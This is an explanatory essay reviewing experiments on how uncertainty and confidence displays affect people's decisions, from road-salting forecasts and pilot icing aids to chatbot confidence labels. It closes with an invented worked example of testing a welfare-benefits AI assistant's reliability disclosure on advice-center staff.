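Weather forecasters have often hesitated to give the public probabilities, for fear that people will misunderstand them. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested this fear in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. In three experiments, participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting brought a $6,000 penalty if it froze, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%.

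Some participants had to decide whether to salt using only the forecast low temperature. A forecast of 34°F could go with a 10% chance of freezing, when salting wastes money, or a 30% chance, when not salting costs $1,800 on average. Other participants also saw the probability of freezing, and they made better decisions both when salting was worthwhile and when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more, which is relevant to AI suppliers that think admitting uncertainty will drive customers away.

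A third group, who saw a recommendation based on the 17% threshold but no probability, made no better decisions than people who saw only the temperature. People who saw both the recommendation and the probability made the best decisions. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to salt, and those who saw the probability did so less. One explanation is that people see a mild night as a forecasting failure if the forecast gave a single freezing temperature, but not if it gave a 30% chance of freezing.

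Bus passengers have a similar problem when an app tells them only that the next bus will come in 12 minutes. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they timed their trips to the stop. The best display stacked 50 dots above a time line, each standing for a 2% chance. If three dots fell before 8:10, there was a 6% chance that the bus would come before then.

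People with the dots earned 97% of what a perfect decision-maker could expect, compared with 92% for those with a single predicted time. Their results also varied less from one decision to the next, by about 3 percentage points instead of 7. A curve showing the cumulative probability worked nearly as well. Written probabilities did worse, by an amount that depended on which probability the sentence gave. A sentence gives only one point on the curve, which may not be the one a cautious passenger needs.

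The five-point gain is modest because people already did fairly well with a single time, but it came from users without special training. Like the chart patterns by Kastrisios and Ware, the dots let people count instead of having to remember what a color meant.

Of these experiments, the one closest to an AI system involved pilots. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an automated aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

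Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, which is the kind of information a model card gives. The other half also saw how confident the aid was at each moment. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better. With 15 pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The comparison is still unusually useful because both groups had some information about reliability, so the benefit came from being able to tell a doubtful diagnosis from a good one.

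Reviews of research on maps are less conclusive. *How to Assess Visual Communication of Uncertainty?* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe, 2014) reviewed studies of how well people read uncertainty on maps and stressed that the best display depends on the task. A companion review with Riveiro, *Evaluating the Effect of Visually Represented Geodata Uncertainty on Decision-Making* (2017), found that showing uncertainty often changed people's decisions, frequently for the better. But the studies' tasks and measures differed too much to support a general ranking of displays. Kastrisios and Ware note that researchers also disagree about whether paler colors convey uncertainty well.

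People can also misread a display that they pay attention to. US hurricane maps show the likely path of a storm's center as a cone, which widens with time only because forecasters are less sure where the storm will go later on. In *Non-expert Interpretations of Hurricane Forecast Uncertainty Visualizations* (2016), Ruginski and colleagues found that people who saw a cone were more likely than people who saw a set of possible tracks to think the storm itself would grow.

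### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the chart rating with the three displays that improved decisions.

| Display | What it describes | In view at the time of the decision? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic chart rating | Quality of the survey | Only if an officer turns it on | Keep farther away, slow down or check another source |
| Road forecast | Chance of freezing tonight | Yes | Salt or don't salt |
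| Bus dots | Chance of each arrival time | Yes | Go to the stop earlier or later |
| Icing aid | Confidence in the current diagnosis | Yes | Try the other response |

The successful displays describe the event that matters to the user. A road manager can compare a 30% chance of freezing with her threshold of 17%. An officer who sees a C has to convert it into a possible error, apply that error to the depths along her route and decide whether the water is deep enough. The New Hampshire displays are promising because they do the conversion and leave the decision to her. A supplier could do the same for its tax assistant by adding "redo this calculation before sending it" to a low confidence figure.

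Visibility matters too, but keeping every warning on the screen is a poor solution. The Dutch Safety Board advised officers to turn on the rating layer while planning a route but not leave it on all the time, because it clutters the chart. *ECDIS application and usability*, a study by Danish accident investigators (DMAIB), describes officers who respond passively to chart-display alarms because the alarms are frequent and seem irrelevant. A warning that appears only when a route crosses doubtful water near a danger would be harder to dismiss as routine.

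A signal also has to distinguish between the user's options. The pilots benefited from seeing confidence change from moment to moment. But if all of a ship's possible routes cross water rated B, the rating can't help the captain choose between them. Even a rating that varies is little use to a captain with only one way into port, unless she can wait for a higher tide or take on a harbour pilot who knows the channel.

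Feedback may explain some of the difference. In the road-salting experiments, people made many decisions and could learn from the results. An officer can cross badly surveyed water for years without hitting anything, and each safe passage makes the warning look less necessary. The *Nova Cura*'s captain had served on the same ship for eight years when he took the northern route.

Of these conditions, the best supported are that a signal should give a probability the user can act on and that it should vary from case to case, because the road-salting and icing experiments compared groups that differed in those respects. The evidence on feedback and alternatives is weaker, because it comes from comparing studies that also differed in almost everything else. The successes all come from experiments, where participants had one task and a display the researchers had put in front of them, while the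 failure comes from working ships, where officers also have traffic to watch, a schedule to keep and a chart full of other symbols. The road forecast might therefore help less when a real manager uses it at the end of a long shift.

Researchers could test the chart rating the same way. They would have officers plan routes past a misplaced reef using stars, dots or ready-made danger zones, then count how many routes hit the reef. JHC/CCOM has been developing an experiment in which professional mariners will compare its two displays with the current method.

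## Whether users of AI systems heed uncertainty displays

When an AI system marks an answer as uncertain, people tend to trust that answer a little less, but in most experiments their final decisions are no better. The exceptions are mainly experiments in which the mark distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The results can look contradictory because researchers measure different things. A user can trust an answer less without checking it, check it and still accept an error, or reject a wrong answer and replace it with their own wrong answer.

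### Earlier results

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI's confidence in each of its predictions. People accepted high-confidence predictions more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. Poelitz and colleagues explain that people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they could not replace the AI's low-confidence predictions with better ones.

Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less. Kim and colleagues reported that participants' accuracy rose, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues, however, describe the result as people generally accepting fewer answers, with no gain in accuracy.

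Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with people's estimates of whether those answers were right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised people's confidence even though the answers were no better. The gap narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' confidence.

### What people say they trust

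The largest recent study, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), measured trust. It included interviews with eight chatbot users, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States between March and June 2025.

Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a houseplant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

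Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The marking affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither affected them much. Warren and colleagues had put high and low markings on right and wrong answers alike, so believing the markings did not help participants judge accuracy.

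The choice of display made little difference to trust. The largest significant gap between two displays was about 0.16 standard deviations. Participants rated the chatbot again after learning whether its answer was right. The effect of the displays disappeared, and trust was 1.94 standard deviations higher in chatbots that had been right than in those that had been wrong.

The disappearance is weaker evidence against displays than it may seem, because a confidence label estimates whether an answer is right and adds nothing once the user knows. The more serious limitation is that the experiment measured only ratings. Participants didn't have to act on the answers, such as by watering a plant or choosing a dose, so the results can't show whether a display would have prevented a mistake.

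In the interviews, people understood confidence percentages in different ways, which may partly explain the small effects. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages received the least initial trust.

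A fact-checking study had a similar result for explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports that people were more confident when the AI was more certain, but that adding an explanation changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Whether they check

Of the 1,000 people Warren and colleagues surveyed, 947 said they checked some chatbot answers, 14 said they checked all of them and 39 said they never did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online or read the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was, although 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice.

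In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded what 192 people without medical jobs did when given eight hard medical questions, along with answers that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had written in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could click on links in each answer or search the web in a panel next to it.

One group saw no uncertainty display. A second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. A fourth saw the doubtful words shaded red.

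People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty display. They also searched the web less, for 25% of questions instead of 34%. One of them did not check because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". The bar and the shading did not significantly reduce either kind of checking.

The diagram may have helped people choose what to check. Those who had it searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, whereas people shown no uncertainty information did not search significantly more when the AI was wrong. The two groups answered about the same share of questions correctly (65% and 66%), so the searches that people with the diagram skipped would probably have corrected few answers. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers,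 but only half of those answers were right.

Villavicencio and colleagues can't say how much of this came from the level of detail. The bar and the diagram used confidence figures that the model generated as text, while the shading used token probabilities, and each display had its own graphic design. They argue that these differences are realistic because each level of detail needs its own method.

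Source links also have mixed effects. Warren and colleagues cite a later experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. People who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some errors. Other studies cited by Warren and colleagues found that people often don't open links, but engage more with evidence in a drop-down panel beside the answer. Several interviewees also asked for excerpts from the source so they wouldn't have to search for the relevant passage.

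Having an AI's advice may itself make people less careful. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who took an AI's advice wrote more detailed responses but did not check the output thoroughly and missed key information. In a second study that randomly assigned who saw the advice, seeing it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves.

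The most common warnings are general ones, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." There is little evidence on how they affect users. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. In a small pilot study of a more prominent ChatGPT disclaimer, people took longer to respond and did more to monitor their own work. Neither result shows that people found more errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such warnings tell users to double-check, but the products give them almost no way to do so.

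### Whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones

The red shading in the medical experiment made people agree with the AI on 73% of questions instead of 67%, though it did not reduce checking. Agreement rose from 52% to 57% when the AI was wrong and from 83% to 89% when it was right. People may have agreed more because they took the unshaded words as confirmed, but the researchers did not test this.

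A change like this can help or harm depending on how good the AI is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right on a share p of questions, and a display raises agreement by an amount d whether the AI is right or wrong. The person's accuracy then changes by

d(2p − 1)

If a person's agreement with the AI rises by 10 percentage points, their accuracy doesn't change when the AI is right half the time, as in the medical experiment. When the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 8 points, although they have become no better at spotting errors and now accept more of them.

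In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made binary judgments with help from an AI that evaluated a photograph and a list of specifications. Showing the two evaluations separately made people follow the AI more often and raised their accuracy, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. If an experiment measures only accuracy, a display can therefore appear to improve people's judgment when it has only made them more likely to follow a good system.

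The clearest improvement in judgment comes from the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, in which 210 people judged recorded moves by an AI system placing puzzle pieces. Participants read the AI's message about each move and said how they would respond. When they saw the original messages but not the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50).

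In another group, the researchers added a precise description of the piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to messages about moves they knew were wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones. They detected errors about as well as people who could see the board.

No real product can use those hedges, because it would have to know which of its answers are wrong. The researchers therefore tried the same hedge on moves where the model was uncertain. The model's uncertainty separated right moves from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). People still deferred to the hedges, but their decisions did not improve.

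The first set of hedges also gives a rough idea of how much an excellent signal can help. These hedges never appeared on a right move, yet people accepted more than a third of the wrong moves and rejected a quarter of the right ones. Participants could not know that the hedges were perfect, though they might have learned this in a live game where their choices had consequences.

Hedges in the wrong places can make users accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Suppose an accountant has 20 answers on foreign pensions, 12 right and 8 wrong, and would normally accept 80% of each kind. If a hedge on every answer cuts that to 50%, she accepts on average 2.4 fewer wrong answers and 3.6 fewer right ones, and 60% of the answers she accepts are still right. With the acceptance rates from the puzzle study, 74% for right answers and 36% for wrong ones, about 75% of the answers she accepted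 would be right.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, or estimated quantities, first alone and then with a language model's advice. Some received advice with a disclaimer about relying on it, some received advice with its uncertain parts highlighted, and others received advice that only implied the answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice.

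Users may catch fewer of an AI's errors with an explanation than with a confidence estimate. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 37.5% of an AI's errors when they saw its estimated chance of being right, but only 16.2% when they saw a fluent explanation. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox", but in August 2026 they revised the paper to report that the differences between their four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single kind works everywhere. The gap is large enough to justify a bigger experiment, but a supplier shouldn't yet assume that it is real.

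### Whether the final decision improves

Uncertainty displays have helped users in several experiments. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference on AI in 2026, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI's advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores raised the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. People who see a low score can solve a logic puzzle themselves because it contains all the information they need, but a layperson can't do the same with a drug dose.

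The experiment closest to a disclosure of local reliability is by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*. They asked 272 people to predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, with feedback after every decision. One group had no AI. The other four saw the predictions of an AI that was right on 32 of the 40 cases, and three of these also received information about its reliability:

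| Group | Information about the AI |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | None |
| Overall accuracy | "80%", stated once at the start |
| Confidence | The AI's confidence in each prediction |
| Local reliability | The AI's accuracy on similar people, shown with each prediction, plus the overall 80% |

The researchers chose the cases so that the confidence and local reliability figures were below 80% on four of the AI's eight errors and misleadingly high on the other four. Both figures helped people judge when to trust a prediction, and local reliability seemed to help slightly more.

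Two papers, evidently on the same experiment, report different results on whether showing users an AI's overall accuracy improves their decisions. Behzad and colleagues write that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions. Wang (2026), who also co-wrote the first paper, writes in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that stating overall accuracy did not help at all, while stating accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. The results may differ because the papers compare the groups differently, but both report that accuracy on similar cases was useful. Wang's paper gives advice for physicians, but the participants were members of the public predicting incomes, so the size of any benefit in a clinic is unknown.

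Written descriptions of where an AI fails can help too. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes an experiment that matches one by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in which people spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images and identified birds. Descriptions of the AI's typical failures helped people notice its errors and rely on it more where it was accurate. A supplier could put such descriptions in a standing document.

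A larger experiment, reported in Welsch's *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), had a less encouraging result. In it, 917 people solved 12 planning and organizing problems with a language model. One group saw a reliability card for each task. Other groups saw contrasting replies from the model, had to pause while working, or reflected after each problem. A control group used the model without any of these additions.

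The cards and the contrasting replies made people's estimates of performance more accurate and reduced overconfidence, but the experiment did not show that any of the measures improved people's solutions.

People may have learned from the cards which problems were hard for the assistant, but not whether their own answer to a hard problem was right. Across all the problems together, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Within a single problem, it showed no clear improvement on average.

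A card like this can improve people's work only if they do something different after seeing it, such as redoing a calculation. In the income experiment, by contrast, people could respond to a low figure immediately by choosing the other of two answers.

Conformal prediction sets, which list several possible answers instead of one, have helped people label images. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with sets that grew with the AI's uncertainty than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that on easy images, the sets did no better than showing the AI's top guesses, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped most with images unlike those the AI had trained on, especially when the sets were small.

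Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) went further and let people choose only from the set. In an experiment with 2,751 participants, this worked better than letting them pick any label, apparently because people who were free to override the set did so too often. The approach suits tasks with a short list of possible answers that people can judge by looking. But it would stop people from choosing the right answer whenever the set left it out, which would be hard to defend to an accountant who knew the law.

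### Why the results are mixed

Poorly targeted signals are the best-supported explanation. Decisions improved in the experiments with good signals but not in those with poor ones.

| Experiment | Quality of the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Too Sure for Our Own Good* | Well calibrated | Accuracy rose by 20% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, researchers' hedges | On wrong moves only | Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78% to 36% |
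| Behzad and colleagues, local reliability | Low on half of the AI's errors | Decisions improved |
| Poelitz and colleagues, model's own hedges | Close to chance | No better decisions |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Not selected for quality | No significant change in accuracy |

The tasks in the table differ too, so the pattern alone doesn't prove much. The two versions of the puzzle experiment are stronger evidence because they differed only in where the hedges appeared.

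*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) also varied the confidence figures shown on a single task, in which people recognized cities with an AI's help. Figures that were too high or too low led people to rely on the AI less appropriately and make worse decisions, and people could hardly tell that the figures were wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers told people when the AI was overconfident or underconfident. People noticed the problem but then trusted the AI too little, so their decisions still did not improve.

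But good calibration may not be best for every purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people worked either with an AI whose probabilities were too cautious or with the same AI after the researchers had corrected its probabilities. Among people who saw the cautious figures, the average calibration error of their own later judgments fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The corrected figures did not help (0.062 before and 0.068 after). The logic-puzzle experiment measured decisions made with the AI's advice, whereas this one measured what people had learned from it, so the two results don't conflict. A supplier of a training tool might reasonably prefer cautious figures, while an accountant choosing which answers to check needs accurate ones.

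Another explanation is that users have no knowledge of their own to check the AI's answers against. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed two-choice questions with an AI assistant. The researchers had picked questions that people usually got wrong and felt unsure about. Across four experiments, people adjusted their trust to the assistant's quality only when they were told the right answers. The participants who took wrong advice about film trivia instead of saying "I don't know" similarly had little knowledge to check it against.

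Expertise offers some protection against bad advice, but experts are also less likely to accept good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares nonexperts judging art with professionals judging skin conditions. The AI's wrong advice cut the nonexperts' accuracy from 51% to 34% and the professionals' from 51% to 44%. When the professionals started with the right answer, they kept it against wrong advice 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the nonexperts. But when they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the nonexperts.

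Expertise may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks and the people both differed. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Much of what looks like good judgment in an experiment with a bad AI may therefore be a general reluctance to take advice.

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation either. People in the puzzle experiment couldn't see the board, yet well-placed hedges let them reject most of the wrong moves. However, they only had to reject a move, not find the right piece themselves. Users without expertise may be able to heed a good warning but still need someone else to supply the answer.

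How accurately users judge their own ability also matters. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 732 people in which AI helped low performers most. But among people of equal ability, it helped those who judged their own ability accurately more than those who did not. An overconfident user can understand "80% likely to be right" and still override the AI's answer because she thinks she is right 90% of the time.

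In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own evidence than because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers concluded that the best arrangement lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives the rest to people. Showing people the predictions to help them decide added almost nothing beyond this arrangement.

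The time and effort that checking takes explain only some of users' behavior. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush, and the findings on drop-down panels suggest that people use easier checks more. But in the medical experiment, people who checked much more did not get more answers right. Making a check easier will help only if the check can settle the question, and a general web search by someone who doesn't know the subject may not.

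Feedback may matter as much as any display. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its advice. Participants in the income experiment got feedback after every decision, so they could learn what a low figure meant. An accountant who asks an AI about a pension, however, may not find out that the answer was wrong until a tax authority writes to the client a year later.

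Users may apply what they learn about an AI system on one task to another task where it doesn't hold. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and found that trust carried over from one task to the next. An accountant who has seen an AI system answer dozens of domestic tax questions correctly may therefore trust it too much on her first pension question, and a warning would have to overcome her own experience.

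In most of these experiments, the participants were members of the public who worked online for small payments, often on questions outside their field and for less than half an hour. A professional who uses the same assistant every day could learn to interpret its uncertainty displays, or could stop noticing them, as many ships' officers apparently did with the chart ratings. The experiments are too short to show which is more likely.

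They also offer little guidance on how people use a range, such as 39% to 78% for an assistant's true accuracy on foreign pensions. Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, registered an experiment on this question in August. Participants will estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI's estimate and a range for the AI's accuracy, and give their own range for how accurate they think it is. Nguyen has not yet published results.

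## A worked disclosure and how to test it on its readers

A supplier can't be sure from those experiments that its own disclosure will work, but it can test the disclosure on the people who will read it.

Suppose a supplier sells an assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits. An advice center, where advisers help the public with their claims, is thinking of buying it. The assistant, the center and all the numbers about them in this section are invented.

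### From the supplier's average to the center's

The supplier tested the assistant on 1,000 questions of four kinds. Cross-border cases involve a client who has lived or worked in another country.

| Kind of question | Right answers | Accuracy | Share of the test | Share of the center's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple eligibility | 588 of 600 | 98% | 60% | 30% |
| Calculations | 235 of 250 | 94% | 25% | 20% |
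| Appeals | 80 of 100 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Cross-border cases | 30 of 50 | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| All | 933 of 1,000 | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

The center gets more of the hard questions, because people with easy ones often sort them out alone. Its expected accuracy is

0.30 × 98% + 0.20 × 94% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.20 × 60% = 84.2%

The center would therefore see about 16 wrong answers in every 100, compared with 7 in the supplier's test, and 14 of the 16 would be about appeals or cross-border cases. The cross-border result is the least certain because it comes from only 50 questions. Its 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%, and that uncertainty alone could put the center's overall accuracy anywhere from 81% to 87%.

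A real chatbot's score has also shifted with the mix of questions. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) examined a chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. The chatbot correctly answered 85% of the study's questions about food assistance. It would have scored between 76% and 82% on the 45-question tests given to caseworkers, which balanced easy, medium and hard questions.

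### Deciding which questions to hand over

The center's manager judges that a wrong answer does about nine times as much harm as a right one does good, since a client who misses a deadline can lose months of payments. With L = 9, the L/(1 + L) rule means an answer should reach a client unchecked only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Simple eligibility questions pass easily, calculations pass narrowly (their interval is 90% to 96%), and appeals and cross-border cases fail.

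| The assistant answers | Questions answered, out of 100 | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 84% |
| Everything except cross-border cases | 80 | 90% |
| Only simple eligibility and calculations | 50 | 96% |

Handing over both weak categories would leave people to answer half of the center's questions from scratch. But an adviser can check an answer about an appeal, because the client's decision letter gives the deadline and the reasons for the decision. Nobody at the center knows enough about foreign benefits to check a cross-border answer. The rule is therefore:

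> Answer questions about simple eligibility. For calculations, answer and list the income and dates used. For appeals, give an answer marked as a draft. For cross-border cases and untested subjects, give no answer, explain why, and pass the question to a specialist. If a missing fact could change the answer, ask for it first.

The supplier has to test this rule as well, because the rule depends on software that recognizes cross-border questions. In the test, the software caught 45 of the 50 cross-border questions and handed over 19 of the other 950 questions by mistake. At the center, where 20 of every 100 questions are cross-border, the system would still answer about two of those 20.

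### The document and the notice

The supplier can now write the one-page document for the center's manager. It begins:

> We tested version 2.4 of the benefits assistant in October 2026. The results expire on April 1, 2027, or earlier if the software or the benefit rules change. The assistant answers advisers' questions about welfare benefits. It uses another company's language model, whose training data we do not know, and the official guidance as of October 1, 2026. Three benefits specialists from outside our company wrote 1,000 questions and marked the answers. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained any error that could affect a client's payments or deadlines.

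The results follow, with an instruction for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Right answers | Likely range | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple eligibility | 588 of 600 | 97% to 99% | Use the answer |
| Calculations | 235 of 250 | 90% to 96% | Compare the income and dates with the client's papers |
| Appeals | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | Check the deadline and reasons on the decision letter |
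| Cross-border cases | 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% | Pass the question to a specialist |

It ends:

> Overall, 93.3% of the answers were right, but 60% of our questions were simple. To estimate your own figure, multiply the accuracy for each kind of question by that kind's share of your questions, then add the results. Of the 20 wrong answers about appeals, 14 gave the wrong deadline. Our software handed over 45 of the 50 cross-border questions in our test, so watch for any it misses. We have not tested questions about self-employed clients, questions in languages other than English, or any other kind not listed here. Our head of testing signs for the results, and the center's manager signs for the instructions. Please report wrong answers to either of them.

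An adviser with a client at her desk won't read this page. When she asks about an appeal, she sees a notice above the answer:

The draft disclosure reads, "In testing, 20 of 100 answers about appeals were wrong, usually because the deadline was wrong. Check the deadline against the decision letter before the client acts."

Answers about simple eligibility have no notice. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) recommends keeping these descriptions simple, giving people something to act on, and using them only for common or serious failures.

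### The reader test

To find out whether the notice works, the supplier can randomly divide the advisers into three groups. One sees no notice, one sees a vague warning that "the assistant can make mistakes", and one sees the specific notices. All three get the same client cases, with real answers from the assistant. Specialists have already marked each answer as right or wrong. The advisers can use their usual papers and guidance, because a notice that tells them to check something can't help if they have no way to check it. For each case, the supplier records whether the adviser would give the assistant's answer to the client.

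The supplier then calculates how often each group accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones. Suppose these are the results:

| Notice | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Vague | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Specific | 93% | 60% | 33 points |

The vague warning made advisers no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It reduced the share they accepted of each by the same amount, so a supplier that looked only at wrong answers would think the warning had helped. With cross-border cases handed over, the assistant would give the center about 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones in every 100 questions. The vague warning would make advisers reject about seven more of the right answers and less than one more of the wrong ones. The specific notice would make them reject one or two more right answers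 and two or three more wrong ones.

General doubt has had a similar effect on real users. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot were less likely to agree with its answer. This helped them reject wrong answers but also made them dismiss right ones, and on balance they did worse. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that a group of community health workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's right answers and 58.7% of its wrong ones.

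### Why accuracy alone is not enough

A reader test that reports only how often advisers end up with the right answer can hide useful information, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Sampura Research led the study, whose authors include researchers at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The accuracy figures are for the most common answer among three people.

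Without help, these groups of three answered 62.5% of questions correctly. When people could choose from three answers suggested by Anthropic's Sonnet model, accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the questions it got right. Sonnet got about 35% of the questions wrong, so the large loss on those and the smaller gain on the rest nearly canceled out.

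In another kind of help, Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and suggested answers to many of them. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong still fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have concluded that this help made people better at overseeing AI.

Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. But differences in ability probably don't explain the result, because a more able group should do better on all the questions, and the people without help did better only on those the models got wrong.

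Two mistakes that the researchers found in their data could also spoil a small reader test. On one set of questions, they had about seven answers per question from people without help and about three from people with it. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than one among three, so the help looked worse than it was. On another set, their software discarded 26% of the answers from people without help because of how they typed them, but almost none from people who had Gemini's help. The supplier of the benefits assistant should therefore count the missing answers in each group before comparing results.

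The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues is a good model for the center's test. The researchers randomly assigned 125 caseworkers to answer 45 questions about food assistance, either alone or with chatbot suggestions, and controlled whether the suggestions were right. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. On the hardest, caseworkers working alone scored 22% and those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, missing more than a third of the questions even with the right answer on the screen. A warning that only made these caseworkers more doubtful could have done more harm than good.

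### Finding out why a notice works or fails

The supplier should also calculate both acceptance rates for appeals alone. The specific notice could produce good overall figures just by making advisers suspicious of all answers about appeals, where most of the errors are. It would then share the weakness of the reliability cards described earlier, which helped people see which problems were hard but not which answers were wrong. If advisers follow the notice and check deadlines, they should reject more of the wrong answers about appeals without rejecting many of the right ones.

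The supplier can also test whether advisers can predict the assistant's errors before they see its answers. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that teaching people a language model's failure patterns improved these predictions but not the accuracy of people and model together. If advisers can't predict that the assistant is likely to get questions about appeals wrong, the supplier needs to rewrite the notice. If they can predict this but still accept wrong answers, they may need an easier way to check them.

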